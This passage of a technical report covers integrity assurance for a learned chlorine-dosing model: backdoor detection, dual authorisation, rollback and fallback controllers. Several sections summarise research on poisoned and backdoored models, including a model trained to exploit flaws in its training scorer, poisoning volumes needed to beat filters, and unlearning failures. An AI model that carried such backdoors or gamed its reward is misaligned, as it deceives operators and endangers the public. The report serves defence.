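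Their other main result covers testers who have the weights and the training data. It applies to particular training methods that draw random numbers, such as random Fourier features, when the attacker secretly controls the draw. It also relies on the unproven but widely held assumption that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve. The theorem shows that no general scanner can be guaranteed to work, though real backdoors are not necessarily all this well hidden.

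The signature construction would hardly fit into the dosing model, because digital signatures usually take several hundred bits and four 12-bit sensor readings provide only 48. A small model is also easier to search. With 50 values for each of the four readings, an ordinary computer could run all 6.25 million combinations in minutes. Engineers could then look for cases where the dose falls although the water gets cloudier. The search could still miss a trigger narrower than the spacing between values. It also becomes impractical if the model uses the last hour of readings, because 12 readings from each sensor make 48 inputs, too many to search this way.

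A validator who has the weights can also use formal verification, which Ashmore and colleagues describe. It proves mathematically that a model has a stated property. For instance, the validator might try to prove that the dose never falls below 1 milligram per litre when turbidity is above a certain value. A proof would cover every input in that range, including the one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby say that techniques for guaranteeing a related property, robustness, have so far worked only on relatively simple systems. That rules out a self-driving car's object detector but perhaps not a formula with four inputs. The proof would not exclude a backdoor that lowers the dose from 1.5 to 1.1, so the engineers still have to choose limits tight enough to exclude harmful changes.

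Researchers have tested white-box searches on language models that they corrupted themselves. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity. The classifiers almost perfectly distinguished inputs with the trigger from those without it. This is promising for monitoring a model in use, but the classifiers do not identify the trigger for a validator, and they can detect it only when it appears in an input.

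*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.) describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic that came closer to what a validator does. Researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the software that scores answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found it by combining searches of the data, tests of behaviour and analysis of the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only submit inputs and read the answers, and did not find the objective.

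The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the teams differed in more than their access. They also knew they were looking for a hidden problem, while a validator checking a monthly release would not know whether there is one to find. The result is still consistent with Banerjee and Aarne's advice to combine white-box methods with audits of the training data.

Current methods cannot detect some forms of poisoning even with that access. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, no technique detects Phantom Transfer attacks or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently harmless output. They also calculate how much data an attacker would need to plant to overcome a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison. If 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens (pieces of text), are enough to create a backdoor, the attacker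 would need to plant 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model far larger than any in the experiment that produced that number.

False alarms make filtering harder at that scale. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of good data would remove a trillion tokens from such a training set. At the waterworks, the same error rate would flag about 1,050 of the year's 105,000 records, or three a day, and a technician could compare those with laboratory samples. People's ability to check what the software flags depends as much on the size of the data as on the cleverness of the attack.

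Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing data filters by planting known malicious samples in the data. The works could test its validator similarly, by mixing deliberately backdoored releases with genuine ones, on test computers only. If the validator finds nine out of ten backdoored releases, the works has a measured success rate for that kind of backdoor. The rate may be much lower against an attacker who knows how the validator searches.

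### What access a validator should have

For a model that can change what a plant does, the evidence favours giving the validator much more than a way to submit inputs. In the Anthropic exercise, the team with only that access was the one that failed, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such access can be useless against a well-designed backdoor. The validator should have:

- the complete release, with its weights, preprocessing code, settings and software libraries, because a fault in any of them can change the dose;
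- the training data and the signed records of how they became the weights, including any records that staff removed;
- the training script and enough computing power to repeat the training, so that the validator can leave out suspicious records and see how the doses change;
- earlier releases, for comparison;
- permission to take samples and measurements at the plant, because access to the historian alone provides no independent evidence.

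This access adds risk, because a validator who can change the release or the historian could sabotage it, and a thief could steal the weights from the validator's computer. Read-only copies on an isolated machine reduce both risks. If the validator signs the test report together with the manifest's hash, the works can confirm that it is installing the release the validator tested.

Suppliers may refuse to hand over weights or training data that they consider trade secrets. An operator can instead ask for an inspection at the supplier's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, with the validator choosing the tests. The validator should still test the exact version that will run at the plant, since compressing a model can change how it behaves. If the supplier allows only black-box tests, the operator can learn how the model performs in ordinary conditions but has little evidence that it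 contains no backdoor. The plant might reasonably use such a model for advice on maintenance dates, but should not let it set the chlorine dose unless separate protection covers both overdosing and underdosing.

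## Dual authorisation: requiring two people to approve a change

A validator's rejection of a release has no effect if the engineer who installs releases can load the file anyway. With dual authorisation, the system blocks an action until two authorised people have approved it. The engineer who copied her own weights to the server on a Friday evening would have needed a colleague's approval before the server would load them.

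Separation of duties is weaker than dual authorisation. One engineer might train the model and another install it, but each acts alone, so the installer could still load the wrong file. Peer review brings a second person to the same work, but in many teams someone in a hurry can skip it. Multi-factor login involves only one person, who proves their identity in two ways. NIST groups the proofs into something the person knows, has or is, such as a PIN, a smart card or a fingerprint. Requiring two proofs makes it harder for a thief to pose as the engineer but does not stop the engineer from making a change alone.

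### How the server enforces the rule

The simplest method builds on the signed manifest, the list of hashes that identifies a release. The loader on the model server accepts a manifest M only if it has valid signatures from two different people on a list of approvers:

```
load only if   valid(σ₁, M)  and  valid(σ₂, M)  and  person(σ₁) ≠ person(σ₂)
```

Both signatures cover the same manifest, so an engineer cannot get approval for one file and then install another.

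The works could instead split a single signing key among n people so that any k of them can use it. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If any two of three people can use the key, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the line. For the line y = 5 + 3x, the key is 5, and the points at x = 1, 2 and 3 have heights 8, 11 and 14. Two people can work out the line and the key from their points, but one person learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the same arithmetic with very large numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit.

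Rebuilding the key on one computer gives an intruder there a chance to copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each holder's device compute part of the signature, so the whole key never exists in one place. For a small works, two ordinary signatures are probably better because they also record who approved the release.

If only two people can approve changes, one person's holiday can stop all releases. Adding approvers solves this but creates more pairs who could collude. The figures below assume, for illustration, that each approver is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others.

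| Rule | Chance of reaching enough approvers | Pairs who could collude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 3 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 10 |

An administrator who can edit the list of approvers without a second person's approval can add an invented colleague and sign under both names. Changes to the list and to the loader's rule therefore also need two people's approval.

### Which changes need two people

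Replacing the weights is only one way to change a dose. The table lists other changes for which the waterworks should require two approvers, with suggested points for the approvers to check.

| Item | What one person could otherwise do | What the two approvers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Edit last winter's records before retraining | A list of every record that differs from its nightly hash |
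| Thresholds and settings | Raise an alarm threshold from 0.80 to 0.98 | Old and new values, and their effect on last month's alarms |
| Signing keys and the approver list | Enrol a second identity | The new approver, in person |
| Backups and earlier releases | Delete the last clean release before installing a bad one | The age and hash of every copy that would remain |
| Logs | Erase the evidence of a change | The reason for the deletion, and who holds another copy |

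Nobody can usefully approve 105,000 records by reading them, so the first row specifies a list of differences. With such a list, whoever edited January's records in August would have had to explain the edits to someone else.

Dual authorisation should not cover every change. An operator can still adjust the chlorine target alone within the signed range, but two people must approve widening that range.

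### What NIST and IEC require

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes dual authorisation as an optional addition to several basic controls. In Revision 5.1, it can apply to privileged commands and other actions the organisation chooses (AC-3(2)), the deletion of backups (CP-9(7)), and changes to selected system components (CM-5(4)). For component changes, NIST expects two qualified people to approve and implement each change, with enough expertise to tell whether it correctly implements what the organisation agreed. *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*, a copy of older NIST text published by the security company Tenable, has a similar control for moving or deleting audit records.

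None of these mentions models or training data. NIST leaves a blank for each organisation to fill in, so the works could write "dosing model releases" there. It also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, but a plant with three engineers has limited scope to do this.

An organisation can follow NIST's recommendations for its most sensitive systems without using dual authorisation for privileged commands. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems* gives starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and none of them includes AC-3(2), the control for dual authorisation.

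IEC 62443-3-3 calls the control "dual approval" and applies it to actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. Only systems at security level 4, the highest, must support it. The waterworks set a target of level 3 for use control on its model server, so a server could meet that target without being able to enforce dual approval. The standard grades only what a system can do, so even a level 4 certificate would not show that the waterworks had switched dual approval on.

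Level 4 is an odd place for dual authorisation if the main worry is an insider, because an engineer with a valid password needs neither the skill nor the resources of a level 4 attacker. The works can reasonably adopt the control well below level 4, since twelve releases a year need only 24 signatures.

### Two approvers and a shared mistake

The usual argument for a second approver rests on multiplying error probabilities. Suppose each approver passes a bad change with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, both pass it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

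Now suppose that a tenth of each approver's failures come from a cause that affects both of them. They may read the same test report, based on the same poisoned records, or have the same manager pressing for a release by Friday. Safety engineers often write this shared fraction as β:

```
P(both pass) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²
             = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)²
             = 0.001 + 0.000081  ≈  0.0011
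```

That is about eleven times the independent figure. Both inputs are invented, so the result should not go in a safety case, but the calculation is useful for comparing remedies. A third approver exposed to the same shared cause would lower the figure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a fiftieth would lower it to about 0.0003. The works would therefore gain more by giving the second approver separate evidence, such as the validator's laboratory results, than by adding a third approver.

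The multiplication also assumes that both approvers are honest. If one of them is the attacker, that person is certain to pass the bad change, and the probability that it gets through goes back to 0.01. For the same reason, the engineer who built the release should not count as one of its two approvers. A works too small to find two other approvers has only one independent check.

People may also become less careful when they know someone else will also check the change. If each approver's probability of missing a bad change rose to 0.1, two independent approvers would both miss it with probability 0.01, the same probability as for one careful person working alone.

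### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals provide the most direct evidence on second checks, because many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them to a patient. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors, whereas the approver in the calculation above caught 99%. A more recent study, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, reports a similar benefit, with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses.

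Other studies found no clear benefit. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that went from two checkers to one for a group of drugs. Staff then reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to show that the second checker was useless, and incident reports miss errors that nobody notices.

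*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Of the three good-quality studies in the 2020 review, one found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, one found none, and one measured only whether nurses followed the rule. Nurses performed the required check for between about half and nearly all of doses. In their own review of 14 studies, Zhao and colleagues found obstacles including interruptions, heavy workload, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check was unnecessary.

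Software can require two signatures on every change, but it cannot make the second person examine the change before signing. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of drug administration, staff performed a median of only one of the seven steps in a double-check. Zhao and colleagues also describe checkers who expect to confirm the first person's answer, leave responsibility to each other, or hesitate to question a senior colleague.

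Fatigue should matter less at the works, which approves one release a month, than it does for nurses, who check many doses a day under pressure. But the approver's task is harder, because looking at a file of weights won't reveal a backdoor in the way that comparing a label with a prescription can reveal a wrong dose.

Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations, and defining what an independent check involves. *Medical error in neonatal units* appears to conflict with the first recommendation. In its survey, Italian units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked everything. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked everything, which is hard to explain if checking made the difference. Units that concentrate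 on high-alert drugs may report more of their mistakes.

The waterworks could apply the recommendation by having the second approver reach a verdict before seeing the first approver's. Each approver could enter the release's error in cold, cloudy water, taken from the validator's report, instead of ticking a box. The junior approver could go first, so that nobody has to contradict a superior. These measures are reasonable guesses from the hospital studies, but no study has tested them on model releases. The waterworks could also test its approvers with deliberately flawed releases, as it might test its validator. At one trial a month, however, it would need about 25 years without a failure to support the assumed figure of 0.01.

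### A trusted co-maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful changes, while other accounts, possibly part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 published two versions containing a backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands through the remote-login service on vulnerable systems.

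Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. No approval procedure had led him to it. Several test editions of Linux already included the backdoor, but it had not reached most systems in ordinary use.

Jia Tan could publish a release alone. Even if Collin had also had to sign, he might well have missed the problem. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in what looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the published archive but not in the public source repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would not have seen the script. Building the archive independently and comparing it with the published one would have revealed an unexplained difference. At the waterworks, the second approver should likewise assemble the release from its approved parts and compare hashes,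 not just read the first approver's summary.

The attacker also spent more than two years earning the right to approve releases. If a project makes people approvers because they have been helpful, a patient attacker could supply both approvers. This is harder at a works where staff meet in person, but they may know a contractor's remote support team only by email address.

### When there is no second person

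Software counts the accounts or keys that approve a change, and one person may control two of them. An engineer might have both an ordinary account and an administrator's account, or know where a former colleague left a smart card. NIST requires organisations to identify each user uniquely, offers an additional control that disables accounts no longer associated with a user, and warns that shared accounts weaken accountability. The works should tie each approval key to a named person, hand over the hardware token in person, and bar anyone who can create accounts from approving releases.

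An outsider may also obtain two people's credentials. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which a single phishing campaign compromises several engineers at an AI company. Two passwords would be little obstacle to such a campaign, but two hardware tokens that each need their owner's touch would be a much greater one, provided that the screen shows the owners what they are really signing.

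Two AI agents built on the same model are a poor substitute for two people. They have the same weights, so an error or backdoor in one is probably in the other, and text that misleads one may mislead both. If 90% of their failures had a shared cause (again an invented figure), two agents that each passed 1% of bad changes would jointly pass 0.9%, so the second would add almost nothing. Agents from different developers would have fewer weaknesses in common, but an engineer who can edit the instructions of both effectively controls both approvals. NIST's text calls for two individuals who are accountable for the change. An agent can still search for differences between releases and give two people a better list to examine.

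Automatic retraining changes a model with no person involved. If the dosing model retrained every night, two approvers would have to sign a total of 730 times a year, and they would probably stop reading what they signed. The works could instead have them approve the process: the training script, the data sources, and a limit on how far any dose may move from its value in the last release that people approved. Software would sign nightly releases within the limit and hold back the rest. Poisoned data could still change doses up to the limit without anyone's approval, so the limit has to be small enough that water dosed at the limit remains safe.

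### One person on shift

Suppose the model begins to propose far too little chlorine when only one operator is at the works. She should be able to switch to the fallback alone, because waiting for a second person would prolong the harm. Older NIST wording, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, barred organisations from requiring dual authorisation when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Revision 5.1 replaces this with a less definite instruction to consider the risk of requiring it in such cases. It is sensible to let one person stop the model from controlling the dosing, but to require two people to authorise putting a new release into service.

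If the fallback needs a changed setting and the second approver does not answer the telephone, the works needs emergency access, a way for one person to bypass the rule and account for it afterwards. NIST provides for an "audited override" that people in named roles may use under conditions set in advance, such as a threat to life. It also has a control that disables emergency accounts automatically after a set time. IEC 62443-3-3 requires systems at level 3 and above to support a supervisor's override for a limited time or sequence of events.

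At the waterworks, the operator could open a sealed envelope containing a hardware token. Using the token would alert the manager and send a record to a log outside the works. The access would expire after two hours. A second approver would review every change on the next working day and reverse any that the operator could not justify.

The review comes too late to prevent harm. An intruder who steals the token, or an operator who invents an emergency, has 54 hours between 3 a.m. on Saturday and 9 a.m. on Monday, and badly dosed water reaches the first customer in 40 minutes. The works can limit the damage by restricting the token to fallback settings within a safe range and to releases that two people have already approved, so that it can never load new weights. It should also count how often staff open the envelope. If they open it every month, the works is in practice back to one approver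 and should pay somebody to be on call.

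## Tested rollback and running without the model

A lone operator can use the token from the sealed envelope to switch the dosing model off and let conventional automation or staff run the process (fallback), or to restore an earlier release that two people have already approved (rollback). Staff can also retrain the model on clean records or try to remove the bad records' influence from the existing model (machine unlearning). The times below are invented.

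| Remedy | What it needs | Time at the waterworks | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | A conventional controller, or staff who can dose by hand | 1 minute | The cause of the fault |
| Rollback | A clean earlier release that still suits the plant | 45 minutes | Bad records in the historian |
| Retraining from clean data | Knowledge of which records are bad | 2 weeks, mostly for validation | Any poison that nobody has found |
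| Unlearning | The same knowledge, and a method that works on this model | Unknown | Possibly the poisoning itself |

### Removing bad records from a trained model

Unlearning is attractive when retraining is expensive. *Delta-Influence* (2024), a paper on unlearning poisons, gives the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the unwanted records. If B is the set of bad records in the data D, then:

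```
unlearn( w, B )  ≈  train( D without B )
```

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested in 2024 whether existing unlearning methods can remove the effects of poisoned data from a model. They asked each method to remove a set containing only poisoned samples, so good records listed by mistake cannot explain the results. *Position* (2026) summarises their finding that the methods often failed to remove the harmful behaviour across several types of attack and several model designs. Poisoned samples teach a model a behaviour rather than a text or picture to memorise, so a model can stop reproducing the deleted samples and still respond to the trigger.

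Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tried several unlearning methods on an image classifier after flipping some of its training labels or planting a backdoor, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer kept the model accurate. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reports better results with a new method for cases where investigators have found only part of the poison. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a further risk, a backdoor that unlearning itself activates.

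The waterworks has little reason to try any of this, because it can retrain its model in an hour. If a supplier offers to "remove" poison from a large language model, the operator should treat the result as a new release and have it validated.

Retraining can also fail, because any poison that investigators have missed will put the trigger back into the new model, as Schoepf and Foster point out. If staff find and remove 60 of 100 edited records before retraining, the other 40 are still in the data. The signed nightly hashes would help because they expose every later edit, including those that don't look suspicious.

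### Restoring the whole release

A rollback that replaces only the weights can produce a combination of files that nobody has tested. Suppose staff restore January's weights but leave February's preprocessing code on the server. This reverses the earlier mismatch between the two months' temperature averages, so the restored model doses as if all the water were 2 °C colder than it is. A hash check of the weights file alone would still pass, because that file is genuine.

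Restoring a model's weights without the matching alarm threshold can cause a similar problem. Suppose January's anomaly detector scored a pump fault at 0.70 and raised an alarm above 0.60, while February's detector scored the same fault at 0.90 and raised an alarm above 0.80. If a rollback restores the January weights but keeps the February threshold, the fault scores 0.70 and no alarm sounds. If the attacker changed only the threshold, restoring the weights does not undo the attack.

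The signed manifest prevents files from different releases from being mixed if the loader accepts only complete releases, but it can't undo changes to the plant's equipment. If technicians replaced the turbidity sensor in March with one that reports in different units, January's release is intact and approved but no longer usable. After each equipment change, the works should therefore record which old releases are still compatible. It should also stop the monthly retraining during an investigation so that the bad records in the historian aren't used to train the next release.

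### Forty-five minutes against forty

Suppose a release starts to underdose at noon. An alarm alerts the operator after 15 minutes, reaching two approvers takes 10 minutes, and restoring and checking the old release takes 20.

```
15 + 10 + 20 = 45 minutes   >   40 minutes to the first customer
```

If the works relies on rollback alone, badly dosed water reaches the first customer five minutes before the dose is corrected. At a flow of 100 litres a second, the pump treats 270,000 litres badly before the correction, and 30,000 of those litres have already passed the first customer.

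Fallback to conventional dosing has to come before rollback. If the operator switches at 12:16, the pump has already treated 96,000 litres badly, and the front of that water is still 24 minutes from the first customer. Neither step corrects water already in the pipe, so staff need those 24 minutes to close a valve, flush the main or add chlorine further along. They can then carry out the rollback without hurry.

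The works could shorten the rollback by having both approvers sign in advance for a return to the previous release. That would save 10 minutes and bring the total to 35, just inside the 40-minute limit. But the pump would still have treated 210,000 litres badly, more than twice as much as with an immediate fallback. So the order stays the same even when rollback meets the limit.

The 15 minutes for detection is the most doubtful figure. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that in a 2026 SANS Institute survey of industrial security, organisations caught only 41% of their incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in the two previous years. The survey covered cyber incidents of all kinds, and a chlorine alarm may well be quicker. But a dose that is slightly low only in cold, cloudy water could go unnoticed all winter, and no rollback procedure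 can make up for detecting it that late.

### A simple controller that can take over

Detection can be much faster if software checks each command before it takes effect. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for this in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that chooses between them.

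Engineers first work out the recovery region R, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the process safe. For each command u from the complex controller, the decision module applies a rule:

```
if every state u could cause before the next check lies in R:   use u
otherwise:                                                       use the simple controller
```

The process stays safe even if the complex controller is wrong or malicious, provided that the simple controller, the decision module, the sensors and the engineers' description of the process are all correct. Bloomfield and Rushby would put this kind of conventional guard around a learned model.

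The waterworks needs a variation because a dose cannot be undone. By the time a probe at the first customer shows too little chlorine, another 40 minutes' worth of badly dosed water is already in the pipe. The decision module therefore has to check each proposed dose before dosing. Suppose chemists use laboratory tests to draw up a small table that the PLC can use without the model. It lists 1.6 milligrams per litre for cold, cloudy water and 1.2 for everything else. The decision module rejects any proposal too far below the listed value.

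The module's limits determine whether it catches a bad dose. The poisoned release outputs a dose of 1.2 in cold, cloudy water that needs 1.5. A module that accepts anything between 1.0 and 2.0 would let that dose through, but one that requires at least 1.4 whenever the water is cold and cloudy would reject it, and the PLC would take over before the pump delivered a wrong dose.

Help Net Security reports that Michael Hoffman, who wrote a SANS report on AI threats to OT, recommends several checks between an AI system and a controller. Software would reject any setpoint that the equipment cannot safely handle, limit how quickly setpoints change, and flag unusual ones. A person would approve any change that affects safety. These are good checks against a setpoint that would damage a pump or trip a shutdown. Equipment limits would not stop the 1.2 setpoint, because any dosing pump can deliver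 it safely.

The decision module should run on the PLC, because an intruder on the model server could otherwise turn it off. The module still shares the turbidity sensor with the model, so slime on that sensor would give both of them wrong readings, and a second sensor of a different type would be worth its cost. Engineers also have to exempt the takeover from the release's limit on how much the dose can change from one interval to the next, because that limit could keep the dose low for several more intervals. After the simple controller takes over, a person should decide when to return control to the model, because an automatic return could make the dose swing back and forth every few minutes.

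### How long a plant can run without its model

Fallback may have to last longer than operators expect. Retraining takes two weeks in the table at the start of the recovery options, and a plant with no clean release to restore would need its fallback throughout. The SANS Institute (2025) found that almost one in five industrial incidents took more than a month to remediate fully.

In a 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control systems, Help Net Security reports. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. Security leaders were much more confident. In a smaller SANS sample, all who answered expected to keep running through a complete compromise of their IT. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables on such problems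 and argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that US AI security policy should make operational resilience a central objective.

The 15% probably understates how many plants could run without a learned model. SANS asked about losing central control altogether, but a waterworks that switches off its dosing model still has its PLC, screens and alarms. Water utilities may also be better prepared than most. In an undated release, the SANS Institute says 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control workstations. That question did not specify a minimum of 48 hours, so the 61% does not contradict the 15%.

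CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. The works could have each shift dose without the model for one day a month to stay in practice and check whether the chemists' table still suits the river.

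### How many releases to keep

Suppose the works keeps only its six most recent releases. In March someone alters records in the historian, and every release from March to September is trained on them. Staff discover the edits at the end of September.

```
Poisoned:  Mar  Apr  May  Jun  Jul  Aug  Sep     (7 releases)
Kept:           Apr  May  Jun  Jul  Aug  Sep     (6 releases)
```

No clean release remains. February's was clean, but the works deleted it in August to make room for that month's release. The works would have had to keep at least eight releases to still have it.

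An operator has to keep at least one more release than the number that could be compromised before anyone notices, and nobody knows that number beforehand. In 27 publicly disclosed attacks on OT between 2000 and 2022, intruders spent an average of 185 days in the stages before the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). An operator that releases monthly would put out about six releases in that time, and some intrusions took longer than the average. These were also conventional intrusions, and poisoned training data might stay hidden for longer because it needs no further activity by the attacker.

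If each release of a small model takes up 10 megabytes, ten years of monthly releases fit in 1.2 gigabytes, so the works should keep all of them. Monthly releases of a 100-gigabyte language model would take up 1.2 terabytes a year. Its operator could keep every release for two years, then only one from each year. In either case, at least one copy should be offline, where an intruder on the network cannot delete it.

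An old release may be clean and still be a poor choice. A model from three years ago was trained before the new farm opened upstream, so its doses may be worse than those in the chemists' table. In that case, the works should stay on its fallback and retrain the model. To do so, it needs old data as well as old weights, with signed hashes that show which records have changed since they were saved.

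### Blocking a downgrade

Every release that the works keeps for rollback has valid signatures, but one of them may rely on a software library in which researchers have since found a flaw, or may underdose in conditions that nobody tested at the time. An intruder who cannot sign a new release could carry out a downgrade attack by using the rollback mechanism to install that old one.

The usual defence is a version counter that can only go up. Android phones, for example, keep a minimum version number in protected storage and will not start system software below it. But a strict counter would also prevent the works from rolling back.

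The works can avoid the conflict by numbering decisions instead of releases. Whenever two approvers want a release to run, whether new or old, they sign a permission that contains the next number k, the hash of the release's manifest M and the name of the server:

```
permission k = ( k, H(M), server ),  signed by two approvers
accept only if   k = n + 1,   then set n to k
```

The server stores n, the number of the last permission it used, in protected hardware. After an ordinary restart, it reloads the release that permission n specifies. Suppose n is 14, and last September's release first arrived with permission 9.

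| What someone presents to the server | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission 9, copied from an old backup | Rejected, because the next number is 15 |
| Permission 15 for the September release, with one signature | Rejected |
| Permission 15 for the September release, with two signatures | Accepted, and the counter moves to 15 |
| The same permission again, after permission 16 has installed a repaired release | Rejected |

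The intruder has the September release and its old permission but cannot create a new permission. The approvers can, so they can roll back to any release they choose.

Approvers can also authorize a rollback in advance. When they sign permission 14 for a new release, they can sign permission 15 for a return to the previous release and lock it away. If nobody uses it, next month's release takes number 15 and the locked copy becomes useless. Anyone who stole the copy before then could use it only to install the previous release.

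The counter must not be stored on an ordinary disk, because an intruder could restore an old copy of the disk and the old number with it. A replacement server needs to get its starting number from a log kept elsewhere. These measures don't protect against two dishonest approvers, or two honest ones who choose a release that turns out to be poisoned. The works should therefore keep a list of releases that cannot be reinstalled, whoever approves them.

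### What makes a rollback tested

Jason Christopher, who wrote the 2026 SANS report on industrial security, said that "an untested assumption is not a capability." A draft NIST guide for manufacturers (2026) uses attack scenarios to show how to restore control systems, because layered defences cannot remove all risk. Testing recovery for a model release requires five decisions in advance.

- The scope should be the complete release on the real type of server, with the switch to fallback and the PLC included. Copying a weights file on an office computer tests very little.
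- The clock should start at the first bad dose and stop at the first correct one. The time must include telephone calls to the approvers, and some drills should take place at night.
- SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year, Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports. A works that changes its model every month might test every quarter, and again after any change to the sensors or server.
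- Staff should write down the success criterion beforehand. For instance, the manifest must match, 200 stored sets of readings must give the expected doses to within 0.01 milligrams per litre, and the dose must stay in the safe range throughout.
- The operators on shift should do the work, while somebody who neither built the release nor takes part in the drill keeps the time.

One successful drill is little evidence of how long the slowest case would take. If conditions stay similar between drills, the next one has a 1 in (n + 1) chance of taking longer than all n before it. After four quarterly drills that chance is still 1 in 5, so the works should leave a generous time margin.

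Exercises often leave out the people who would do the work. The leaders in the SANS survey required IT security staff in 83% of their discussion exercises, but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%. There is some evidence that testing helps. Among organisations that test at least annually and include OT fully in their recovery plans, 46% said they could bring their most critical facility back within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are self-assessments, and organisations that test regularly may simply have more money and staff.

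### An update that went everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike rolled back the update after 78 minutes, but this was too late for many customers. Computers that crashed during start-up could not reliably download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

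The update was a configuration file. CrowdStrike let customers delay new program versions, but it sent configuration files like this one to all customers at once. Its checking software had a bug and passed the faulty file. The company later introduced staged releases for such files.

A water company with 30 dosing stations could run a new release at one station for a day, then at five, and then at the rest. It should stage changes to a threshold the same way as new weights. Staging catches faults that appear quickly, such as a crash or a dose in the wrong units, but it would not catch a backdoor that only cold, cloudy water triggers if the company installs the release in July.

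The repair also must not depend on the part that has failed. If the model server can receive an old release only through software that the new release has crashed, staff cannot roll back. A separate way to start the server, such as from a read-only disk, avoids this. Staging matters for the rollback too, because returning to an old release is also a change. While every station runs on its fallback, the company has time to restore one and watch it before restoring the other 29.

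### Checks before the model returns

One of the ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents that NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA published on 16 October 2026 concerns recovery. As the National Law Review describes it, an organisation should do the following before it restarts an agent:

- rebuild from verified baselines, including the weights, surrounding code and tool settings;
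- fix or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited;
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work;
- verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices focus on actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. The poisoned dosing model therefore falls outside their main subject. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to adapt its general incident response guidance to AI but has set no deadlines.

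The checks still transfer well to a plant. At the waterworks, staff would load the restored release with the pump still on its fallback, and test the alarm, the log and the switch back to the PLC. They would then run the readings from the day of the incident through the restored release and compare its doses with the chemists' table. They should also replay the bad release's proposals through the decision module. If the module accepts them again, restoring the old model has not fixed the limits, and the pump should stay on its fallback until engineers have tightened them.

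## How integrity assurance fits a safety engineering review

After staff have restored a clean release and tightened the limits on the PLC, safety engineers still have to decide whether a learned model with those protections is safe enough to dose drinking water. They make such decisions through a review process much older than machine learning. They start from the harm a plant could cause and work back to what each component must achieve, which also determines how much integrity evidence the model needs.

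### Where integrity evidence enters

The steps below regroup the eight in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) and add control of later changes.

| Step | What engineers produce | Integrity evidence that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Define the system | Its boundary, parts and operating conditions | The release's manifest, and a list of who can write to each data source |
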